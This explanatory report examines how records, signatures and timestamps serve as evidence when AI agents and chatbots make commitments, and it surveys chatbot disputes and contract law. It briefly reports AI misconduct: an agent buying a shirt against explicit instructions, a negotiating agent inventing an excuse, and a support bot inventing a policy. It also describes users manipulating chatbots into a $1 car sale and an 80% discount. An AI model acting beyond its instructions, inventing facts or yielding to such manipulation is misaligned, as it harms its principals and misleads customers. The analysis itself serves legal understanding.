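# Records and Evidence for Commitments Made by AI Agents

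## What a dispute over an AI agent's commitment has to prove

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for someone, such as ordering and paying for goods, negotiating a price, or answering a customer's question. The agent is not a legal person, so a promise it makes binds either someone else or no one. When two sides later disagree about what the agent agreed to, records are often the only evidence, because no human watched the exchange. The outcome then depends heavily on which records exist and who wrote them.

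Deals of this kind already happen. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the AI company, 69 employees each got an agent and a $100 budget, and for a week the agents traded the employees' belongings over the office chat system. The agents made offers, countered and closed in ordinary prose, and no employee signed off on a deal before it became final. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and handed over the goods. (Anthropic added that this is not how it thinks agents should work in the real world.)

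For now, consumer products give agents less autonomy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that this safeguard will not and should not last. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* that Visa also likes the idea of agents paying without human approval. In business purchasing, agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

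### The parties and their commitments

The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator runs the agent and controls its software and logs. A firm with its own purchasing agent may be both, while someone who shops through a chatbot is the principal and another company is the operator. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, and it may have an agent too. The law firm Linklaters distinguishes agents that deal directly with a merchant's site from agents that deal with other agents. The payment firm, such as a card issuer or processor, moves the money.

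A commitment is any statement or act by an agent that may bind its principal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that under US contract statutes an agent can probably bind its principal even when no human reviews the deal. Offers and acceptances are familiar examples. In Project Deal, one agent made an offer by proposing $65 for a broken folding bike, and the other accepted by agreeing to that price. A payment is also a commitment, and a seller may point to it as evidence that the buyer accepted the other terms. Promises about policy or service are commitments too, though they need not involve bargaining. For example, a support agent might tell a customer that the shop takes returns for 90 days, and the customer might rely on that.

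When an AI agent's purchase goes wrong, each party tends to have a plausible account. *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays, and Who Can Prove It?* (2026), by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes four. The user says they never approved this price or this renewal. The merchant says it received a valid order through an approved channel and delivered. The payment firm says it saw a valid credential. The platform that supplied the agent says it followed the user's settings. All of them may be sincere, and each holds a different part of the evidence. The user has a rough memory and an account page, the platform has prompts and settings, the merchant has checkout and delivery records, and the payment firm has data about the charge.

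### What a click used to settle

The documentation for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in 2025, notes that payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. According to FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, merchants treated that click as authorized because the action, the account and the person were so closely linked. The click also marked the moment of acceptance, on a page that showed the goods, the price and the terms. It was therefore fair evidence of who acted, whether they meant to, what they accepted and when.

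In disputes over online click agreements, the parties argued about whether the link to the terms was visible or whether the user had to tick a box, but they knew which moment was at issue. With an AI agent, that moment can be unclear. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* describes how the user may give a broad instruction weeks before the purchase, the software may choose the merchant later, and the terms may appear only at the instant of buying, on a page the user never sees.

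### The questions a dispute raises

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of how accurate records can still fail to settle a dispute. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but none of these records links the charge to the task. A dispute over the shirt would involve proving several separate things, and evidence for one may be useless for proving another.

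The first question is what the human authorized. Fraud with stolen credentials fits a familiar category. FBT Gibbons expects more difficulty with what it calls misauthorized transactions, in which the principal delegated something to a genuine agent but the result falls outside what the principal had in mind. Wagman imagines a family vacation with a $5,000 budget, for which the agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and accepts an airline's counteroffer that quietly drops the checked bags. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, attributes the problem to details that nobody mentioned. For example, a connecting flight can satisfy every stated preference and still leave the passenger only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

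An exact copy of the instruction and the agent's settings when it acted would establish what the principal said. Some disputes will still depend on what the principal's silence meant, which these records would not settle however good they were.

The parties also have to establish which agent acted, and for whom. Luitel points out that a retailer may recognize the company behind an agent but not the particular agent, while the payment service labels the same customer differently. Identifying the agent is also not enough if an application still holds a valid access token (data that a website accepts as proof of permission) from an approval the user gave weeks ago. The retailer may accept that token and complete a sale even though the user asked the agent only to search today. The token shows that the agent had access, but not that the user wanted this purchase.

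The US standards agency NIST is seeking public comment on how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorization so that nobody can credibly deny them later. Its draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), doesn't answer these questions yet. The proposed project would begin with agents inside organizations, where the organization can see and control more, and would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which may well include a counterparty's agent.

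The next thing to prove is what the agents said and accepted. Agents negotiate in prose, which can include invented facts. In Project Deal, one agent excused a late reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new place. This did no harm, but a similar invention in a sale could misstate stock or delivery dates, and a summary of the conversation might well omit it. Acceptance is also hard to establish. FBT Gibbons lists the events that might count as acceptance: the user's first instruction, a standing setting, a confirmation in the chat, an automated click, a request from one program to another, or the authorization of the payment. These prove different things. For example, a payment authorization shows that the payment system recognized the transaction, but it is little evidence of whether the principal agreed to a particular clause.

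A separate question is which terms applied, because the merchant, the marketplace, the agent platform and the payment provider may each have their own. Terms can also change between the instruction and the purchase. The cases FBT Gibbons considers likely include a household agent that buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription, and a company's purchasing agent that places a routine order after the supplier has rewritten its limits on liability. The firm advises saving a timestamped copy of the actual terms when the deal closes, because a reference to what the website usually says is not enough.

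All of this presumes a record that people can trust, which requires both integrity and completeness. Integrity means that no one has changed the entries since they were written, and completeness means that everything that happened was recorded. A log with only unaltered entries can still be missing the one message that mattered.

*Right to History* (2026) argues that researchers and companies have built ways to limit agents but not to produce durable evidence of what they do. This claim helps promote the recording system the paper proposes, though the shirt example also suggests such a gap. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require an agent to keep real-time records if a user has authorized it to act on their behalf. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

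The last question is who bears the loss. Wagman lists five candidates: a user whose instruction was unclear, the company whose model misunderstood it, a merchant whose agent bargained the terms down, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment firm that processed the charge. Wagman sees no current rule for choosing among them. FBT Gibbons predicts that where contracts and settled law give no answer, the party with the most complete and usable record will be best placed, partly because it can frame the dispute first. But even perfect evidence of an agent's bad judgment would not settle who should pay for it.

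### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and attestations

Much of the technical work on these records uses four basic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. Anyone can compute it, and the same input always gives the same result. With the common method SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. For a good method, nobody knows a practical way to find a second document with the same hash as the first. Someone who noted the hash of a contract in March can therefore check in June whether a file is the same contract. However, a person who can replace both the file and the noted hash can hide a change. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how AP2 uses hashes to tie a mandate, AP2's signed record of what a human authorized, to the contents of a particular transaction.

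A digital signature is a code, made with a private key, that shows which key approved a piece of data and that the data are unchanged. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If a seller signs the message "one desk, $90" and the buyer changes the price to $60, the check fails. The check identifies only a key, and connecting that key to a person or a company takes further evidence. If the operator holds the key, a valid signature shows that the operator's system approved the message, but the human may not have known about it. Wagman adds that even with better key management, a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest.

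A timestamp records when something happened or when a record existed. The simplest kind uses the computer's own clock, which whoever runs the computer can set. A stronger kind comes from an outside service, which receives the hash of a document, adds the time and signs the two together. If such a service signed the hash of a price list at 10:02 on March 3, the price list existed by then, but it could have been written a year earlier.

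An attestation is a signed, checkable statement about a fact, such as which software ran on a machine. For example, a security chip in a server might sign a statement that the machine loaded the program whose hash begins 7c1e. An outsider who trusts the chip can compare that hash with the hash of the version the operator promised to run. A match doesn't prove that the program then behaved sensibly, particularly if it leaves its decisions to a language model.

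### The chair purchase

In a constructed case, a firm tells its agent to buy up to 200 chairs at no more than $150 each. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent and accepts 200 chairs at $142 each, a total of $28,400. The deal also requires the firm to reorder every year, and the firm disputes that obligation.

The agent stayed within its limits on price and quantity, since 200 chairs at $150 would have cost $30,000. The instruction did not mention repeat orders. If each reorder matched the first order, the second year would bring the total to $56,800.

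| Question | The firm | The seller |
|---|---|---|
| What did the human authorize? | The instruction covered one purchase and gave the agent no power to commit the firm to later years. | The firm let its agent settle the terms of supply, or gave the seller good reason to think so. |
| Which agent acted? | The agent that accepted was running software or settings that the firm had not approved. | The acceptance came from the firm's own agent, with credentials the firm had issued and not withdrawn. |
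| What did the agents say and accept? | The agents discussed chairs and a price, and no message mentioned a reorder. | The offer included the reorder duty, and the firm's agent accepted the whole offer. |
| Which terms applied? | The seller added the clause after the acceptance, or put it where the agent never received it. | The clause was in the version the seller's agent sent beforehand, and a timestamp from an outside service confirms the date. |
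| Is the record unaltered and complete? | The seller's copy has gaps or later edits. | The firm's log leaves out messages that the seller's copy contains. |
| Who bears the loss? | The seller could easily have pointed out an unusual duty, or the operator's software overstepped. | The seller relied reasonably on the acceptance, and the firm chose how much freedom to give its agent. |

If an outside company operates the firm's agent, that company has an interest in showing that the agent followed the firm's settings. It also keeps the log that would show whether the agent did. The payment firm has less at stake and less evidence to offer, since its data may cover a $28,400 charge but nothing about next year.

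## Disputes over what chatbots promised

Most real disputes so far have involved simpler software than the agent in the chair purchase. A chatbot tells someone about a refund, a price or a rule, and the company then disowns the statement. Seven incidents between 2022 and 2026 suggest what evidence survives and how much it matters. Three led to rulings. The other four ended in a company's own decision or only in publicity, so they settle no point of law.

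### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip.

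Moffatt booked a flight out for $794.98 and, five days later, a flight back for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on November 17, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline therefore could not plausibly deny what the chatbot had written, so the dispute was about who was responsible for it.

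Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. He answered that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Later accounts, including one by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

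The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a contract to give a refund. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The screenshot proved only what the statement was. Rivers inferred reliance from Moffatt's behavior, which included asking about bereavement fares by phone, applying within days and pursuing the refund for months. On carelessness, Rivers noted that the airline never explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

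Air Canada lost several points because it supplied no evidence. It gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used. It relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but did not provide the relevant part. Rivers held that a company cannot base a defense on a contract it does not produce. Air Canada also asked for credit for a $200 coupon but gave no evidence that Moffatt had accepted the coupon.

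The airline also disputed Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare, about $380 each way, but offered no figure of its own. Rivers drew an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party withheld evidence because it would not have helped their case. Moffatt got the figure from a phone call with an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking. A recording of that call could have changed the case if it showed the employee warning that the airline refused requests made after travel, since Moffatt could then hardly have claimed to rely on the chatbot. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned the subject.

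Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. Rivers made two $10 arithmetic errors, both of which reduced the damages. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions, and it can accept evidence that a court would exclude.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

On April 3, 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German company that sells cosmetic treatments, answered three questions about the company's managing directors, two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. It described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor has a specialist qualification, and the last two specialist titles do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and attached a record of the answers.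 The company had already admitted in a letter that its chatbot gave these answers, calling them a regrettable technical oversight.

The company argued in court that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused its answers. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument and treated the answers as the company's own conduct under unfair competition law. The German law firm Härting explains that the decision depended on whether the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it.

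The court found evidence of that influence in the changes the company made after the association complained. The company had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The company also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes.

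The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, forbids the company to repeat the claims and defines them by reference to the copy the association attached, making that copy part of the order. The company must pay €260 for the association's warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case, and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. The association did not have to show that any customer had lost money. The court left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked a false answer with leading questions. In such a case, a record of the answer without the questions would be of little use.

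DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German cases may be part of a trend in which courts in effect hold companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their own websites. The law firm found no similar US decision as of June 2026, and the German case was still on appeal. Moffatt does not fully fit strict liability, because the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care, though it required little proof.

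A Chinese court had already reached a different result in a case about an explicit promise. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the legal newspaper 浙江法治报, reports that in June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the app insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's admissions information, the app admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

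The court ruled in December 2025 that the promise did not bind the company. It reasoned that software without legal personality cannot act as anyone's agent or messenger, and that the company had not used the model to convey its own intention. It also found that ordinary business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise, and that the company had never indicated it would be bound by the app's output. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that neither side appealed.

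The user's negligence claim also failed. He said the false information had cost him a chance to apply, but offered no evidence of loss. The company had warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. The full judgment was not public as of February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so it is unclear from published accounts how the court treated the chat record.

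The contrast with Moffatt is due partly to differences in law and partly to differences in the facts. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about the airline's own fares on the website where it sells them. The Chinese app answered questions on any subject, and the company did not offer compensation for errors as part of its service. Moffatt had also bought two tickets in reliance on the chatbot's answer, while the Chinese user had already noticed the error when the app made its promise.

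### BMW Toronto's buyback offer

In mid-2026 Zack Giacomelli's BMW X3 needed expensive repairs, and he asked the dealer, BMW Toronto, whether it would buy the car back. He soon received a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto". According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Quinn offered C$27,162.79, the amount Giacomelli still owed on his loan. When he asked for more, Quinn replied that the higher amount seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, and proposed to "lock in today at 3:30". A sales representative then phoned to withdraw the offer, said that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made a mistake, and offered C$20,000 instead.

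The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that Giacomelli had the texts and shared them with CBC. When CBC contacted the dealer, the dealer agreed to pay the original C$27,162.79, about C$7,163 more than it had intended. No court considered the matter.

UCDA, an Ontario dealers' association, thinks the dealer would have won. UCDA's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* argues that Giacomelli never accepted the first offer, because asking for a higher price was a counteroffer, which in law rejects the original offer. The salesperson then withdrew the original offer before anyone had accepted it. The association adds that Ontario law requires a signed written contract, and that a chatbot can't be registered with OMVIC, as car salespeople in Ontario must be.

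The general rule about counteroffers is sound, but applying it requires the exact wording of the messages. A seller who demands C$28,500 rejects the lower offer, while one who only asks whether the dealer could go higher leaves it open. The press accounts paraphrase Giacomelli's message, so they may not show which of these it was. They also disagree about the amount, although this doesn't affect the argument. Jalopnik gives $28,500 and The Autopian $28,000, though both rely on CBC.

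The association's argument also leaves out Quinn's reply. If "sounds reasonable" and an appointment to "lock in" amounted to acceptance, the two sides had a deal at the higher price before the salesperson called. The remark about the team suggests there was no acceptance, because it left the decision to someone else. The Miami Herald also reports that Giacomelli accepted the C$27,162.79. If he did so before asking for more, his counteroffer could not have rejected that offer.

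If Giacomelli had not accepted the offer, as the more common account has it, UCDA is probably right that he had no contract at the original price. The argument that the offer was withdrawn is stronger than the argument that he made a counteroffer, because it holds even if he only made an inquiry. If the signature requirement applies as UCDA describes, his claim would fail whatever the texts said. Contract law also has separate rules for offers made by mistake.

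In Moffatt, the Canadian tribunal awarded compensation to a customer who had spent money because of a false statement. It did not enforce the chatbot's promise. Jalopnik and The Autopian both cite the case as a sign that the law favored Giacomelli, but by his account BMW Toronto withdrew its offer within moments, and nothing in the reports suggests that he had given anything up by then.

The cause of the error is also uncertain. Scott Shadbolt, a sales manager, told CBC that a human employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealer's offer, and that the dealer had set Quinn up only to relay offers made by humans. *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), a trade editorial in Canadian Auto Dealer, relays the explanation that the chatbot confused the two figures. Giacomelli's texts could not show whether the chatbot received bad information or misread good information.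 To establish that, the dealer would need a record of what the employee entered.

### A $1 car, an 80% discount and an invented policy

In 2023 Chris Bakke got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. In the exchange Bakke posted on social media, the chatbot twice adds "that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies". According to Gilbert + Tobin, Bakke had first told the chatbot that every other offer was irrevocable. Jalopnik calls this a trick and contrasts it with Quinn's unprompted offer. Neither account mentions a lawsuit or a delivered car, so the only evident harm was embarrassment.

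Read alone, the Tahoe chatbot's reply sounds more binding than anything Quinn or Air Canada's chatbot wrote. But the earlier messages show how Bakke got the chatbot to write it, which makes it much weaker evidence of a deal. A screenshot of only the last reply would leave those messages out.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, which is weak evidence that the events happened. According to the post, a customer spent an hour persuading a small British firm's chatbot to create a discount and then raise it to 80%. The chatbot issued a code, but the ordering system rejected it, so the customer put the code in the order's comments and paid a deposit on goods worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally honor their chatbots' promises because customers cannot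 know which ones are authorized, but accepts that this customer's conduct made the case simpler.

In 2025 a support chatbot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, told users about a login policy that did not exist. Users were being logged out when they switched devices, and those who asked for help got an email from the chatbot, "Sam", saying that this was expected under the new policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Fortune mentions reports of users cancelling their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a co-founder, corrected the statement on Reddit. Neither outlet gives a figure for the losses.

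The invented rule only took something away from customers, so Cursor could resolve the matter by disowning it. The public evidence was fragile because eWeek took the email's wording from a Reddit post that has since been deleted. The original email is more durable because the sender and recipient normally each have a copy, whereas a customer may lose the text of a website chat when the window closes.

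### Whose copy survived

In five of the seven incidents, the main known record of the chatbot's words came from a customer, a user or a claimant: Moffatt's screenshot, Giacomelli's texts, Bakke's post, the email to Cursor users and the German association's attachment. The British account seems to come from the business, judging by the post's title. The published accounts of the Hangzhou case do not identify who supplied the chat. None of the seven accounts describes a company producing its own log.

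This count does not show how often customers keep copies, because disputes without a customer's copy rarely become known. Someone who closed the chat window without saving anything has little to send to a tribunal or a journalist.

Disagreement over the chatbot's exact words also had little effect on the three rulings. A company log would mostly have helped establish the surrounding facts.

| Incident | What ended it | What a company log could have added |
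|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A ruling for the customer | Whether Moffatt opened the linked page, and how many other customers got the same advice |
| Aesthetify | A ruling against the company, on appeal as of June 2026 | Whether prospective patients had received the same false answers |
| Hangzhou AI app | A final ruling for the company | Which warnings were on the screen when the app made its promise |
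| BMW Toronto | The dealer's decision after CBC called | What the employee entered, and when each message and call took place |
| Chevrolet Tahoe | Publicity | Any messages missing from Bakke's post |
| British discount | The owner's cancellation | The full hour of messages, and the system's refusal of the code |
| Cursor | A public correction | Which users had received the invented policy and needed a correction |

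A company has a reason not to volunteer a chatbot log that could hurt its case. If Air Canada's log had shown hundreds of customers receiving the same wrong advice, the case for carelessness would have been stronger. But withholding evidence is also risky. The tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure for the fare because the airline was best placed to supply the real one and didn't.

The Hangzhou company won partly because it could show what it had told its users. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG concludes from the case that AI providers should keep incident logs and dated versions of their on-screen warnings and terms. Without these records, a company that has redesigned its app since the conversation would struggle to prove what the user saw.

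## When an agent's commitment binds the person behind it

Air Canada had to pay Moffatt for its chatbot's misleading answer, and the Hangzhou court held that a chatbot's promise bound nobody, but neither chatbot had made a deal on someone's behalf. When an agent makes one, the other side has to establish that the exchange formed a contract and that the contract binds the agent's principal, the person who put it to work. US statutes from 1999 and 2000, written with simpler software in mind, settled much of this. They help less when an agent works as designed but accepts something its principal never wanted.

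### The US statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model state law from 1999. Every US state except New York has adopted it, some with changes. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. An AI agent that buys chairs fits this definition. UETA applies only if the parties agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this from their conduct, and a firm that sends an agent to buy online would struggle to deny that it agreed.

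Section 14 covers contract formation. Under the Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The record therefore has to show an exchange that amounts to an offer and an acceptance, but not that any human read it. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button they are free not to click and have reason to know will complete the deal. In that case, the record should also show what the person could see on the screen.

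Under the section, ordinary law determines the terms of the contract. A seller can cite the section to answer the objection that nobody approved the deal, but not to prove that the deal included a particular clause.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. A party may prove this in any way, including by showing how reliably a security procedure identified the sender. The official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool and its actions as those of the person using it. The seller therefore needs evidence that the acceptance came from a particular agent and that the firm was using that agent. A login record or a digital signature can provide part of this evidence.

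The comment refers to the person "operating or programming" the machine, but it is somewhat unclear who that is when a shopper gives the instruction and another company runs the software. Even when a message is attributed to someone, its effect under section 9 depends on the context and on anything the parties had agreed.

Section 10 covers changes and errors, but only in limited circumstances. Suppose two firms agree that their systems will repeat every order back for confirmation. The buyer's agent orders 200 chairs, a fault turns this into 2,000, and the seller's system skips the confirmation that would have caught the error. If the buyer followed the procedure, it can avoid the erroneous order. To prove its case, it would need a record of the agreed procedure, its own confirmation messages and evidence that the seller sent none.

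Another rule in the section protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 22 instead of 2. The individual can avoid being bound by the order if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also notify the other side promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot waive this protection by agreement. The useful evidence is a record of the checkout screens and of when the individual discovered the error, along with the notice and proof of return.

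Neither rule fits an agent that accurately sends an acceptance its principal regrets. A shopper could argue that their own AI agent's error counts as theirs, but the rule's wording covers an error "made by the individual". Section 10 leaves other cases to the parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake. In most states, a party can undo a contract because of its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake seriously changes the bargain and the party did not bear the risk. The party must also show either that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A record for this purpose has to show something about what the other side knew, and that evidence is usually in the other side's files.

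The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no attribution test of its own, so the evidence needed to prove attribution is the same as under UETA section 9 or whatever other state law applies. UETA also covers retaining records (section 12) and using them as evidence (section 13). Separate payment rules determine who bears an unauthorized charge.

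### Why an electronic agent is not an agent in law

The word "agent" is misleading here because agency in the common law is a relationship between two persons. Both agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control, and the one who acts takes on duties of loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, excludes computer programs as agents because they cannot hold rights or owe duties, and treats them as instruments of the people who use them.

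Whether a commitment binds the person behind it matters mostly when software exceeds its authority. A human agent binds the principal by acting within actual or apparent authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority depends on what the counterparty reasonably believes about the agent's authority, provided the belief can be traced to the principal. If a human agent has neither, the principal usually isn't bound, and the counterparty may have a claim against the agent personally. A program has no money to pay such a claim, and the statutes don't clearly release its user from the commitment.

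A court could still apply these rules by analogy. The instruction and settings would then be the main evidence of actual authority. Evidence of apparent authority would have to come from what the principal had shown the counterparty, such as credentials, a statement of the agent's limits or a history of honoring its deals. A spending cap that the counterparty never saw would not help the principal dispute apparent authority.

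Under agency law, a principal can also ratify an unauthorized deal, which means adopting it after the fact. To do so, the principal must know the important terms and accept the whole deal. A note of when a manager first read the contract can therefore decide whether the deal was ratified.

### The UN model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template for countries to adopt as legislation. It covers deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and systems whose outputs vary, so it includes agents built on language models without depending on a definition of AI.

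Articles 5 and 6 mostly remove objections. A court may not deny effect to a contract solely because no person reviewed the software's actions, or solely because the terms are in computer code or incorporate changing information, such as a market price. Under these articles, a party still needs proof of the terms, including the price the system used at the time.

Under Article 7, if the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide lists facts that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The person doesn't have to know about the individual action, and a surprising result alone is not a reason to deny attribution.

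This suits the common arrangement in which an outside company runs the agent. According to the guide, article 7 applies regardless of who operates the system and preserves any claim the user has against the provider. A buyer could therefore owe a seller for a bad purchase but recover the loss from the operator, if the buyer can obtain the operator's records.

Under Article 8, unless the parties agreed otherwise, the counterparty may not rely on an automated action if the party to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some countries thought their existing law was enough.

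Evidence for the first condition would include the kind of deal, past dealings, trade practice and what the user had learned about how the system works. For the second condition, a party needs the messages that reached the counterparty, or proof that a reasonable trader would have noticed something wrong. The guide adds that article 8 can make a single term unenforceable while the rest of the contract stays in force. It does not assign the burden of proof.

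Article 9 preserves any other law that requires disclosure about an automated system. The guide mentions operation logs as an example but notes that the parties may be unable to get them when a third party provides the system. Article 10 prevents a party from excusing a breach of the law merely by pointing to its software. A claimant under that article needs evidence of the breach but does not have to explain what happened inside the program.

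The drafters considered another rule for determining what a party intended or knew when software acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. They dropped the rule and left the question to judges.

There is no sign yet that any country has enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's September 1 overview of enactments (2026) can't rule out an enactment, because it covers eleven model laws, the newest from 2022, and omits this one. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade also covers automated contracting, but it too has no legal force until a country enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. Kern's *From Code to Consent* describes differing national solutions as an obstacle to using AI in cross-border trade, and that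 obstacle remains for now.

### Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the most detailed judgment on mistakes in contracts made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded, and both firms used deterministic programs.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Quoine accounted for about 98% of the market-making trades on its own exchange, so the exchange gradually ran short of offers. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, whose program had too few market prices to work from and had fallen back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

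Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause that made filled orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defense was that the two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore's common law, one party's mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, can give relief if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The court rejected the defense by four votes to one.

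The majority found no mistake about a term of the contract. Both sides' programs had worked as their programmers intended, and the customers' false belief was that the exchange would not break down. The judges relied on an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The seller could enforce the sale even if he knew of that belief, unless he also knew that the trainer thought the seller was promising old oats.

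The majority then considered what B2C2 knew. It rejected Quoine's proposal to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, because they had chosen to trade without meeting. For deterministic programs, the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind from the programming until the contract formed, so a party that discovers the problem and leaves the program running to profit from it can still lose. The programmer need not foresee the particular mistake, as long as they know, or have reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and they set out to exploit this.

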